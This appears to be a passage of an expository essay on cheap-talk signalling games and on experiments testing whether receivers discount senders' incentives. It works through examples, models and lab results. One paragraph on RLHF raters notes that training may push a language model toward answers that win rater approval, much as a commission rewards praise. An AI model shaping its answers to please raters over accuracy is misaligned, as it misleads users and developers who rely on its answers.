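# Whether receivers anticipate how senders' incentives distort the messages they receive

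## What would it mean to allow for a sender's incentives?

In strategic communication, the sender of a message gains or loses depending on what the receiver comes to believe. The sender might be a shop assistant on commission, or a doctor who refers patients to a clinic she partly owns. Economists and psychologists have asked how much receivers should trust such senders, and have run experiments to measure how much they do. The second question makes little sense without an answer to the first, because "people are too trusting" means that they trust more than they should.

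Terms such as "sender" and "receiver" come from a family of simple games, and Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe the basic version in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender privately knows some fact about the world, called the state, and chooses a message. A receiver reads the message and takes an action that affects them both. The messages are cheap talk, which means that sending one does not itself make the sender better or worse off, and the receiver cannot verify it. The paper begins with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which the sexton of a Boston church hangs lanterns in the belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Because both men want Revere to give the right warning, the sexton has no reason to mislead him, and Revere can take the lanterns at their literal meaning once they have agreed on the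 code.

Most sellers are not in the sexton's position.

### The seller and the commission

Suppose a man sells second-hand bicycles, half of them good and half bad. He knows whether each bicycle is good or bad (the state), but the buyer does not. He calls every good bicycle "good". He usually admits that a bad bicycle is bad, but with probability *q* he calls it "good" too. His incentive is what he gains when the buyer believes him.

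Start with *q* = 0.2. Out of 100 bicycles, the seller praises all 50 good ones and 10 of the bad ones. A buyer who hears "good" is therefore looking at one of 60 praised bicycles, 50 of which deserve it, and should believe with probability 0.83 that this one is good. Now the shop owner introduces a commission on each sale, and *q* rises to 0.6. The seller praises 80 bicycles, 30 of them bad, and the right belief drops to 50 out of 80, or 0.625. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the general result:

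belief after "good" = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

| Chance that the seller praises a bad bicycle (*q*) | Bicycles praised, per 100 | Bad ones among them | Correct belief after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 30 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the Bayesian benchmark, which is the belief a receiver would reach by applying Bayes' rule to how senders actually behave. Discounting means believing a message less than its literal meaning warrants because of the sender's possible motives, and the benchmark gives the right amount of discounting. A credulous receiver takes every message literally, so their belief stays at 1.00 in every row. The commission should lower a buyer's belief by about 21 points, so a buyer whose belief falls by 5 points has made some allowance for it, but only about a quarter of the full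 correction.

Even if the seller praises every bicycle, the buyer should stay at 0.50, where he started. The praise is then worthless, but it isn't evidence against the bicycle, so a buyer who drops to 0.3 on hearing it is too suspicious. This seller also never calls a good bicycle bad, with or without a commission, so a buyer who responds to the commission by doubting everything he says is wrong to doubt him when he calls a bicycle bad.

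The size of the right correction also depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, writes the rule for any prior (the belief held before the message arrives). In the seller's case it becomes *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*), where *p* is the share of good bicycles. If 80 percent of the stock is good, the same increase in lying (*q*) lowers the correct belief from 0.95 to 0.87, a fall of 8 points instead of 21. An experimenter who sees a small drop in trust therefore needs to know the receivers' priors before calling it too small.

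The benchmark depends on what senders do, so the size of the commission matters only if it affects their behavior. If the seller is too honest to respond to the money, the buyer should ignore it too. The benchmark is therefore demanding in practice, because someone buying his first bicycle has never observed *q* and has to guess it. If he guesses badly, he can miss the benchmark even if his reasoning is sound. The benchmark also differs from the equilibrium models of game theory, which derive how senders would behave if sender and receiver each responded as well as possible to the other. Real senders may be more honest than that, in which case receivers should trust them more.

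### The level of trust and its response

A buyer can be wrong about sellers in general or about how a commission affects them. These errors are independent, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

Suppose a wary buyer puts the chance of a good bicycle at 0.60 whenever he hears praise, both before the commission and after it. Before the commission, his estimate is 23 points too low. Afterwards it is within 3 points of the benchmark, so a researcher who met him only then would call him an excellent judge, even though he has not reacted to the commission at all. He shows incentive neglect, which means failing to change one's trust when the sender's incentive changes, whatever one's general level of trust. A trusting buyer who goes from 0.95 to 0.74 corrects fully for the commission, although his estimate is about 12 points too high both times.

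Comparing how much receivers trust messages with how often the messages are true, under a single incentive, cannot show whether receivers anticipate what incentives do. A researcher needs to observe senders and receivers under at least two levels of incentive, preferably assigned at random. Even distrustful receivers may ignore incentives. In an experiment on political messages, Thaler found that receivers, on a rough comparison, trusted senders less than the senders' truthfulness warranted, yet did not adjust for whether the senders were paid to be rated truthful.

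Both the level of discounting and its response to the sender's incentives can be too large or too small. A buyer who discounts a seller's claims too little may buy a bad bicycle, while one who discounts them too much may pass up a good one. The second loss is harder to see because buyers don't complain about bicycles they didn't buy. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reviews earlier research on advice and concludes that people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest discount the advice too little and often erratically, and that some may discount it too much.

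When individual adjustments are erratic, their average can be misleading. If half of all buyers ignore the commission and the other half disregard praise altogether, so that their belief falls from 0.83 to 0.50, the average belief drops by about 17 points. That looks like four-fifths of the correct adjustment, even though half the buyers haven't adjusted at all and the other half have adjusted far too much.

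### Predictions, stated trust and actions

Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they use indirect measures, which often give different results. Some ask receivers to predict how often senders lie, some ask how far receivers trust a particular message, and others watch what receivers do.

Even a perfect reasoner's forecast of how often a sender lies is a different number from his distrust of a given message. When *q* is 0.6, the seller calls 60 percent of bad bicycles "good", which is 30 percent of all bicycles, and 37.5 percent of his "good" messages are false. A respondent asked "how often does he lie?" may have any of these figures in mind. To turn a forecast of lying into the right degree of trust, the receiver must also account for the prior and the truthful messages, and he may forecast well but get that step wrong.

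Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it, so a lie need not deceive. A receiver who expects lies may therefore be completely unharmed by them. For example, a seller who praises every bicycle when half of them are bad is lying about the bad ones, but he does not deceive a buyer who knows his habits.

People may also hold a general view about senders but not apply it to the one they are dealing with. Sah and colleagues cite medical research in which many patients readily accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine this of their own doctor. In a survey about doctors, these patients would seem alert to conflicts of interest, yet they might trust an actual recommendation just as much as if they had never considered them.

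Stated trust has its own problems, and a careful payment rule can reduce some of them. Thaler asked receivers for the probability *a* that a message was true and awarded points in proportion to 1 − (1 − *a*)² if it was true and 1 − *a*² if it was false. For someone who believes the message with probability *b*, the expected score changes with *a* at the rate 2(*b* − *a*), so it is highest when *a* = *b*. Overstating or understating the belief lowers expected earnings, but not by much. Thaler considers that receivers might rate senders generously out of kindness, or use ratings to express a political loyalty. He therefore also had receivers separately predict how truthful senders would be. If ratings didn't change while predictions of honesty fell, kindness would be a plausible explanation. If neither changed, receivers probably hadn't noticed the incentive.

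Many studies use vaguer questions than this. Sah and her co-authors measured trust by asking people how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that their adviser had put their best interests first. That is a reasonable question about motives, but the answers have no Bayesian benchmark, so they can show that trust fell but not whether it fell by a quarter of the right amount or by twice the right amount.

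Actions are the evidence furthest from belief, even though they seem the strongest because people back them with money. In *Do Liars Believe?*, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) ran a laboratory game much like the bicycle example. The state was equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The receiver could keep $10, or invest it and get $18 in the favourable state and nothing in the unfavourable one. The sender earned $13 whenever the receiver invested, and so always wanted the receiver to believe the state was favourable. Sixty subjects chose a strategy for each role, then predicted the choices of the others in their session, earning $5 for each correct prediction.

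When the state was unfavourable, 60 percent of senders reported it as favourable. Subjects had predicted about 65 percent on average, so if anything they slightly overestimated how often senders would lie. Yet 40 of the 60 subjects invested on a favourable message. By their own predictions, investing had the higher expected payoff for 21 of those 40, but not for the other 19. Attitudes to risk, which Sheremeta and Shields measured separately, did not explain the choice to invest. Given what senders did, investing returned a little over $11 on average, compared with $10 for not investing. Someone looking only at actions would therefore credit all 40 with sound judgement, including the 19 whose own predictions did not favour investing.

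The payoffs in that game also show that actions are a coarse measure of beliefs. A receiver who cares only about expected money should invest whenever his belief exceeds 10/18, or about 0.56. In the bicycle seller's example, the correct belief is 0.83 before the commission and 0.625 after it, so he should invest in both cases. An observer who saw only his choices could not tell whether he had made the full 21-point correction or none. But a receiver whose belief slipped from 0.57 to 0.55 would stop investing, even though his belief had barely changed. A receiver who refused to invest when the correct belief was 0.625, out of a general feeling that paid senders lie, would give up $1.25 in expected value each time.

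People can even trust advice less and follow it more. In the first experiment that Sah and colleagues report, advisers recommended one of two dice lotteries to a stranger, and some advisers won a prize only if the stranger took the lottery with the worse prizes. That conflict of interest raised the share of bad recommendations from 7 percent to 77 percent. Among people who received the bad recommendation, those whose adviser disclosed the conflict trusted the advice less than those who weren't told, but 81 percent of them followed it, compared with 53 percent of the others. Recipients could see both lists of prizes, so ignorance of the prizes doesn't explain the difference. Sah and her co-authors attribute it to social pressure, because after disclosure, turning down the advice meant openly denying the adviser a prize. If the experiment had measured only compliance, disclosure would have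 appeared to increase trust.

The right measure depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants fewer people to buy bad funds cares about purchases. But whether receivers anticipate distortion is a question about their beliefs, and a prediction, or a rating elicited with carefully designed payments, is better evidence of those than a purchase.

### Raters as receivers and senders

Developers also use judgements of trust to build AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters score or compare a language model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then uses its scores to adjust the language model towards answers that raters prefer. A rater is a receiver when she judges an answer, because earlier rounds of training may already have pushed the model towards answers that win approval. This matters even if the model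 wants nothing, because training rewards answers people like, much as a commission rewards praise. When the rater reports her verdict, she becomes a sender to the developer. She knows how closely she read the answer and what she thought of it, but the developer does not, and her pay may depend on her speed or on her agreement with other raters. The Bayesian benchmark therefore applies both to the rater's trust in the answer and to the developer's trust in the rating.

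## What do models predict for receivers who allow for incentives and for those who do not?

The bicycle example took the seller's lying as given. Game theorists instead derive what a sender says from what he wants and how he expects receivers to interpret it. The receivers' reasoning then determines both what they believe and what the sender finds worth saying.

### When both sides reason perfectly

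*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the model on which most of this work builds. In its most common version, the state *x* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For example, *x* could be the share of her savings that a client should put into a fund, which her adviser knows. The client picks a share *y* and loses (*y* − *x*)², so she wants *y* to equal *x*. The adviser loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)², so he wants *y* to exceed *x* by *b*, and both of them know this bias. If *b* is 0.1, he wants her to invest ten percentage points more than is good for her.

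If the receiver believed the adviser, he would say 0.4 when he knew that the right share was 0.3. If she subtracted 0.1 from whatever he said, he would say 0.5. He would respond to each correction by exaggerating more, so he cannot credibly tell her the exact share.

A vague code can survive. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. Suppose that the adviser says "low" when the state is below some boundary *t* and "high" when it is above. A client who hears "low" knows only that the state is between 0 and *t*, so her best action is the midpoint, *t*/2. After "high" it is (1 + *t*)/2. An adviser who knows that the state is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages, which means that the action he wants, *t* + 0.1, lies halfway between the two actions he can get:

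*t* + 0.1 = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 1/4

This gives *t* = 0.3, with actions of 0.15 and 0.65. The adviser tells the truth because lying would move the client's choice further from the one he wants. If the state is 0.2, for example, he would like her to choose 0.3, and saying "low" leads her to choose 0.15. He would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available would lead her to choose 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

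De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, use the same game on a scale from 0 to 10, where a bias of 1 puts the boundary at 3. Their rule for larger numbers of intervals is that each is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, three intervals can't fit when the bias is 0.1, because their total length would have to be more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. The same rule gives the most informative equilibrium for other biases.

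| Bias *b* | Boundaries | Client's possible actions | Her average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The adviser's bias makes the client's estimates less precise, but it does not mislead her on average. If he shared her interests, she would make no error, and if he said nothing, her average squared error would be 0.083. Her estimates match the average state behind each message, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high", so her errors cancel out after either one.

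The adviser gains nothing from his bias either. The client invests 0.5 on average, which is the average of the state, and her imprecision hurts him as much as it hurts her. His average loss is 0.041, against 0.01 if he could commit to telling the truth. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) note an awkward implication in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*. If every investor reasoned like this client, a bank that both rates shares and earns fees from the companies behind them would want to split the two businesses without a regulator requiring it, since the conflict of interest would only make its research less useful.

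The model cannot represent exaggeration either. "Low" and "high" could be any two words, provided both sides know the code, so no message is too optimistic in itself. There is also always an equilibrium in which the client ignores the adviser, who therefore has no reason to say anything informative. Yet stock analysts do publish recommendations that are too optimistic when read literally, and some investors act on them. To explain this, a model must include receivers who believe what they read.

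### Credulous receivers and inflated language

Suppose the receiver is credulous with probability *a* and otherwise sophisticated, meaning that she knows the sender's strategy and reasons correctly from it. The sender cannot tell which kind he faces. To keep the algebra simple, let the state *x* be any real number, and suppose the sender always adds a fixed amount *d* to the truth. A credulous receiver then acts on *x* + *d*, while a sophisticated one subtracts *d* and acts on *x*.

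For this to be an equilibrium, the sender must not want to add slightly more or slightly less than *d*. If he adds a little more, both kinds of receiver raise their action by the same small amount. The sophisticated receiver's action was *b* below what he wanted, so this helps him at the rate 2*b*, with probability 1 − *a*. The credulous receiver's action was already *d* − *b* above what he wanted, so it hurts him at the rate 2(*d* − *b*), with probability *a*. The gain and the loss balance when

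(1 − *a*)*b* = *a*(*d* − *b*), which gives *d* = *b*/*a*

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, and Kartik and colleagues both derive this strategy, *x* + *b*/*a*, by solving a differential equation.

With a bias of 0.1, a sender who knows that his receiver is credulous adds 0.1 to the true value and gets exactly what he wants. He adds 0.2 if half of receivers are credulous, and 1.0 if one in ten is. Only the risk that a credulous receiver will go further than the sender wants limits his exaggeration, so he exaggerates more when he is less likely to meet one.

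The average error across all receivers is *a* × *b*/*a* = *b*, however many of them are credulous. If a campaign turned nine in every ten credulous people into sophisticates, those nine would make no error, but the tenth would be wrong by 1.0 instead of 0.1. A researcher who measured only the average error would find no improvement, and with squared losses the overall outcome would be worse.

Kartik and colleagues show that the formula also holds for an analyst who addresses a whole market and cares only about its average response. He always gets the average he wants because he can mislead the credulous investors as much as necessary. But a sender facing one receiver of unknown type has an expected loss of *b*²(1/*a* − 1), which grows as the receiver becomes less likely to be credulous.

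Most real scales have a top, and a sender who has reached it cannot exaggerate further. Ottaviani and Squintani model such a bounded scale. Under their formulas, on the 0-to-1 scale with a bias of 0.1 and half of receivers credulous, the sender adds 0.2 to every state below 0.76 and claims the maximum for every state above it. Sophisticated receivers therefore learn the exact state when it is below 0.76 and act on 0.88 when they hear the maximum.

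| Share of credulous receivers | Error of a sophisticated receiver | Error of a credulous receiver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | – |
| Half | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| All | – | 0.009 |

Sophisticated receivers do far better when some of the others are credulous, because the sender then uses more precise language. The sender also exaggerates more when some receivers are sophisticated, which leaves the credulous ones worse off. A receiver does better if the sender knows she is credulous than if he knows she is sophisticated. The credulous receiver's estimate is nearly always 0.1 too high, but the sender gives her a precise figure, and she benefits more from that precision than she would from being right on average.

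Ottaviani and Squintani state that last result without any condition on the bias, but it holds only when the bias is below about a third of the scale. At a bias of 0.4, the sophisticated receiver learns nothing and has an average squared error of 0.083, compared with 0.117 for the credulous receiver. *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024) finds a version of the result in a different kind of model, where the sender supplies an interpretation of data that the receiver doesn't know how to read. A receiver who is aware of the sender's incentives is harder to divert than a naive one, but would sometimes prefer to be naive.

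Individuals still have no reason to stay credulous, because whatever senders do, a receiver who decodes their messages correctly does at least as well as one who doesn't. Credulity helps receivers only because senders know about it. The result is more troubling for a regulator, since teaching people about senders' motives can reduce how much information senders pass on. Ottaviani and Squintani would rather reduce the bias itself, for example by cutting the ties between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them. However, their argument depends on which equilibrium people play. They also show that Crawford and Sobel's interval codes survive if credulous receivers are rare enough, but only if sophisticated receivers respond to unexpected messages in rather implausible ways.

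Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, adds senders who always tell the truth. In her model, a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. Suppose, for example, that some advisers are honest and the rest claim the maximum, 1.0, whatever they know. A claim of 0.9 can then only come from an honest adviser, so the client should believe it completely. A claim of 1.0 almost always comes from a dishonest one, so the client should keep roughly her prior belief. A client who discounted every claim by the same fraction would get both wrong.

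### Receivers who reason a step or two ahead

Sophisticated receivers in these models know the sender's strategy exactly, which is a strong assumption when they have never met the sender before. Level-k models relax this assumption by having each player assume that the other reasons one step less than he does, and respond as well as he can to that assumption. Vincent Crawford first applied the idea to communication in 2003, to messages about what the sender intends to do (Lafky, Lai and Lim 2022, *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*). Later researchers extended it to messages about facts that the sender knows.

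The reasoning usually starts from honesty. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes him. In the linear example above, a level-1 sender expects to be believed, so he adds *b*. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts *b*. A level-2 sender expects that subtraction, so he adds 2*b*. In general, a level-*k* sender says *x* + *kb*, and a level-*k* receiver subtracts *kb*. Researchers number the levels in slightly different ways.

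With a bias of 0.1, a level-2 sender who knows that the state is 0.3 says 0.5. A credulous receiver acts on 0.5, and a level-1 receiver acts on 0.4, which is what the sender wanted. A level-2 receiver correctly acts on 0.3. A level-3 receiver overestimates how much the sender exaggerates and acts on 0.2. So the same model can produce receivers who are too trusting and receivers who are too suspicious, depending only on how their number of steps of reasoning compares with the sender's.

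The model also predicts how receivers respond to a change in incentives. Suppose the bias doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The level-2 sender now adds 0.4 instead of 0.2. A level-1 receiver who knows about the change subtracts 0.2 instead of 0.1. Her correction is half the right size both before and after the change, so her adjustment to the change is also half the right size. She understands that a larger bias means more exaggeration, so she doesn't show incentive neglect, but she stops one step short in working out how much.

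Level-k reasoning can explain overcommunication, the common experimental finding that more information passes between sender and receiver than equilibrium allows. People who stop reasoning a step or two from an honest starting point keep some of that honesty, so their messages still track the truth, whereas equilibrium reasoning continues until none of it is left. The main difficulty with the model is that a researcher who may choose both the starting point and the mix of levels can fit many patterns of behavior. The explanation is therefore convincing only if separate evidence shows that people think in these steps.

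### Cursed receivers

A credulous receiver relies too much on the link between what the sender knows and what he says, while a "cursed" receiver relies on it too little. A cursed receiver knows how often senders use each message overall, but underestimates how much the message depends on the state. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin described such players in *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005), taking the name from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder overpays because he forgets that the other bidders' lower bids were information about the value.

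The degree of the mistake is a number χ between 0 and 1, and the cursed belief is a weighted average:

cursed belief = χ × prior belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

At χ = 0 the receiver is Bayesian. At χ = 1 she is "fully cursed", meaning that she thinks the seller's message is unrelated to the bicycle's quality and so keeps her prior belief. With the commission, the benchmark belief after hearing "good" is 0.625. The credulous buyer's belief is above this, at 1, while the fully cursed buyer's is below it, at 0.5.

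Unlike a cynic, a cursed receiver is as slow to learn from a sender's admissions against his own interest as from his self-serving claims. When the seller admits that a bicycle is bad, which he does only when it is true, the fully cursed buyer still thinks it has an even chance of being good.

The fully cursed buyer also misreads silence. Suppose an independent mechanic will certify any good bicycle for free, and the seller shows the certificate whenever he has one. Anyone can check a certificate, so even a cursed buyer believes it. If the seller shows nothing, the bicycle must be bad. But the fully cursed buyer does not ask why a seller with a good bicycle would have kept quiet, so she still puts the probability that the bicycle is good at 0.5, when it should be 0. The same error that makes her discount cheap talk too much makes her too trusting when the seller is silent.

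| Buyer's belief that the bicycle is good | After "good" | After "bad" | After silence, when a good bicycle would have a certificate | Fall in belief after "good" when lying rises from 20 to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bayesian | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Half cursed (χ = 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fully cursed (χ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

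In the last column, neither the most trusting buyer, who never doubted the seller, nor the most distrustful one, who never listened to him, responds to the commission. The half-cursed buyer makes half the right adjustment, even though her level of trust after the commission is only 6 points below the benchmark. Finding that receivers respond too little to incentives therefore does not show that they are gullible.

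A fully cursed buyer can also be right by accident, as when the seller praises every bicycle, which makes the praise uninformative. Experiments can therefore detect cursedness only when messages carry information.

### Senders who dislike lying

In the models so far, every receiver who believed part of a biased message either made a mistake or could rely on someone else's mistake to restrain the sender. Receivers may also have a reason that doesn't depend on mistakes, because senders may find lying unpleasant, fear getting caught, or have to spend effort faking evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) represents all of these with a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie.

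In the bicycle shop, a dislike of lying explains why the size of the commission matters. A seller who cares only about money and expects praise to help would praise every bicycle, whether the commission was one dollar or a thousand. Suppose instead that sellers dislike lying to different degrees, and that the discomfort is equivalent to losing between $0 and $50, spread evenly across sellers. If a sale earns the seller $10, 20 percent of sellers find a lie worthwhile. Adding a $20 commission raises this to 60 percent, which gives the two figures in the earlier bicycle example. With the commission, a buyer who thinks a praised bicycle is good with probability 0.625 trusts the seller by the right amount, because 40 percent of sellers would admit that a bad bicycle was bad.

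With a continuous state, lying costs also produce exaggeration, but no receiver is fooled. Suppose again that the sender wants the receiver to overshoot by *b*, but now every receiver is sophisticated and exaggerating by *d* lowers the sender's payoff by *cd*². If he exaggerates slightly more, his payoff rises at the rate 2*b* through the receiver's response and falls at the rate 2*cd* through lying costs, so he chooses *d* = *b*/*c*. The receiver subtracts this amount and learns the truth, so in Sobel's terms the sender lies but does not deceive.

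The sender keeps exaggerating, even though he bears a penalty for lying and fools nobody, because receivers expect exaggeration. If he told the truth, they would mark his number down and act on one below the true value. Academics face this problem with reference letters. When every professor calls every student outstanding, a professor who calls a good student "good" hurts her chances.

Kartik and colleagues solve the case where the state has a minimum of 0 and no maximum. A sender at 0 tells the truth, and exaggeration rises gradually towards *b*/*c* as the state rises. With *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, and a sender at 0.28 exaggerates by 0.18. Kartik proves that if the state also has a maximum, then under his main assumptions even very high lying costs cannot make the sender reveal every state. The sender reveals low states but makes the same top claims for different high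 states. The outcome approaches honesty as lying costs grow. When they shrink, the sender pools most states under highly inflated claims, and with small enough costs the receiver generally learns no more than she would from one of Crawford and Sobel's interval codes.

These patterns look much like those that credulous receivers produce. Kartik shows that the chance of meeting a credulous receiver enters the sender's calculation in the same mathematical form as a cost of lying, because in both cases a bigger claim eventually hurts him. On the 0-to-1 scale with *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, the sender starts claiming the maximum at a state of about 0.76, the same threshold as when half of his receivers are credulous.

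### What would tell the models apart

Senders' messages are therefore poor evidence about which model is right. If senders with a bias of 0.1 add 0.2 to the truth, half of their receivers may be credulous, the senders may dislike lying (with *c* = 0.5), or they may be level-2 thinkers who don't mind lying and expect level-1 receivers. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to see how receivers respond to more than one claim and more than one incentive.

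| Receiver | Action after a claim of 0.3 | Action after a claim of 0.9 | Change in the action after 0.9 if the bias and the exaggeration both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Level-1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Bayesian | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Half cursed | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Cursedness pulls every action towards the prior average of 0.5, whereas level-k receivers subtract the same amount from every claim. The half-cursed receiver therefore acts like the credulous one after a claim of 0.3, but is more sceptical than the Bayesian after a claim of 0.9. The level-1 and half-cursed receivers respond identically to the change in the bias, so an experiment that varied only the incentive would not distinguish them. If senders exaggerate because some receivers are credulous, individual receivers should fall into two groups, one subtracting nothing and the other subtracting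 0.2. If lying costs are the whole explanation, all receivers should subtract 0.2, a difference that an average across receivers would hide.

Models based on lying costs and models based on credulity also predict different effects of warning receivers. Suppose senders learn that their receivers have just had a lesson in spotting exaggeration. If senders had been holding back for fear that credulous receivers would overreact, they should now exaggerate more, but if they had been holding back because they dislike lying, they should not change their messages.

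The evidence so far is mixed. De Haan and colleagues fitted several equilibrium models to the choices in their own experiment, where senders could also burn money to make a message more credible, and Kartik's lying-cost model fitted best. But level-k is not an equilibrium model, so this result is not evidence against it. Lafky and colleagues set out to compare the two explanations directly. Their subjects played two communication games and also reported private information to the experimenter, with no receiver to influence. In the games, pairs of subjects in the same role exchanged written advice on how to play, which gave the researchers a record of their reasoning. Subjects also knew whether a round counted towards their opponent's pay, so any kindness should have led them to play differently in the rounds that did.

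In Lafky and colleagues' experiment, honesty towards the experimenter was a poor guide to honesty in the games, and most of the truth-telling about private facts was what a self-interested sender would have chosen given his beliefs about receivers. They conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. However, their private-information game could reveal little about lying costs, because a sender who expected to be believed never had to choose between money and honesty. The sender knew whether a color was blue or green, and could name either color or say that it was one or the other. When it was blue, sender and receiver both did best if the receiver knew it. When it was green, a sender who expected to be believed earned 10 by saying so, 30 by saying it was blue, and 50 by saying that it could be either, which is true. A bicycle seller who expects the buyer to believe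 him does have to choose, because he gives up the sale if he calls a bad bicycle bad. Level-k reasoning about the buyer cannot explain why he would do that, but a cost of lying or concern for the buyer can. To isolate the cost of lying, an experiment of this kind therefore also needs a way to remove concern for the buyer.

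## Do receivers in cheap-talk experiments discount enough?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the sender's incentive, knows the state and records every message. She can work out how much each message revealed about the state, given how senders behaved, and compare this with how receivers responded. Many papers instead compare receivers with the equilibrium of the game and conclude that they trust messages too much. Receivers do rather better, at least on average, when compared with the best response to senders' actual behavior.

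### How trust changes as interests diverge

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's model. Each session had four senders and four receivers, who played twelve rounds with a state between 1 and 4. As the two sides' interests diverged, messages became less informative and receivers' actions matched the state less often, though the drop in matching was clear only between treatments with sufficiently different gaps in interests. This drop doesn't show that receivers became warier, because it would also occur if senders hid more and receivers trusted them as before.

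*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports a larger experiment that makes it possible to separate the two. The computer drew a state from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the sender sent a number, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points for matching the state and less the further her action was from it. The sender did best if her action exceeded the state by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals everything at the lowest bias and nothing at the highest. Both players saw the bias and the payoffs for both roles. The three main sessions had about 30 students each. No two students were paired more than once, and the computer reassigned roles every round.

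Cai and Wang measure trust by the correlation between message and action, which fell from 0.97 at the lowest bias to 0.54 at the highest. But the correlation is perfect both for a receiver who believes every message and for one who subtracts 4 from every message, so it can't be used to tell whether receivers discount enough. A better measure is how much receivers raised their action for each extra point in the message, compared with how much the true state rose. Cai and Wang's regressions imply the following figures.

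| Sender's bias | Rise in the average state per extra point in the message | Rise in receivers' action per extra point | Receivers' average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 102 |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 84 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 66 |

At every level of bias, receivers relied on differences between messages about as much as they should have, so they showed no sign of incentive neglect. But the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. Receivers could see the sender's bias on their screens, and because the roles kept changing, most had recently been senders themselves and had to decide how much to exaggerate. Patients and investors rarely have either advantage.

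### The average receiver and the actual ones

Receivers can respond correctly to differences between messages and still choose actions that are too high after every message. Cai and Wang's counts from 580 rounds with the largest bias partly show this pattern.

| Message | Times sent | Average state when senders sent it | Receivers' average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
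| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The average message was 2.2 points above the average state, and the average action was 0.6 points above it, so receivers removed about 70 percent of the exaggeration. The state was lower on average after a message of 5 than after a message of 3, because many senders who saw a 1 added their bias of 4. Receivers nevertheless chose slightly higher actions after a 5 than after a 3.

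Receivers removed 70 percent but earned only 66 points on average. By the same counts, they would have earned about 72 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. They would have earned 58 by taking every message literally and 77 by giving the best reply to each message.

Receivers were nearly right on average, yet they earned less than someone who never read the messages would have. They lost most of the money because their actions were scattered around the average. A receiver who always chose the group's average action for the message she got would have earned about 76. After a message of 9, the best reply was 6, but about half of the receivers chose an action between 7 and 9, and nearly all the others chose one between 4 and 6. Some discounted far too little and others too much, and the penalty for large errors was steep. In two further sessions with gentler penalties, receivers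 facing the largest bias earned about what they would have earned by ignoring the messages.

*Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* (Minozzi and Woon 2018) provides a second comparison with real senders. The state was a number from −100 to 100, and the sender could say only "High" or "Low". The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 30 above the state or, in later rounds, 60 above it. When the bias was 30, receivers who heard "Low" chose −49 on average, close to the average state of −47. Those who heard "High" chose 44, while the average state was 31. If senders had said "High" exactly when the state was above zero, the right choice would have been 50, so receivers made about a third of the correction they needed.

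That third may be slightly unfair to receivers. A receiver in this game lost points in proportion to her error, so her best action was the median of the states in which the message was sent, rather than the average. A few senders who say "High" when the state is very low pull the average down more than the median.

In a parallel treatment, senders committed in advance to a cutoff above which they would say "High", and receivers committed to an action for each message. Receivers chose nearly the same actions as before, but this time they were right, because the senders' cutoffs were close to zero. Receivers seem to have started from the literal meaning of the messages and discounted it slightly, whichever senders they faced. If so, they were right in this treatment more because of how the senders behaved than because they anticipated it.

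### When following the message pays

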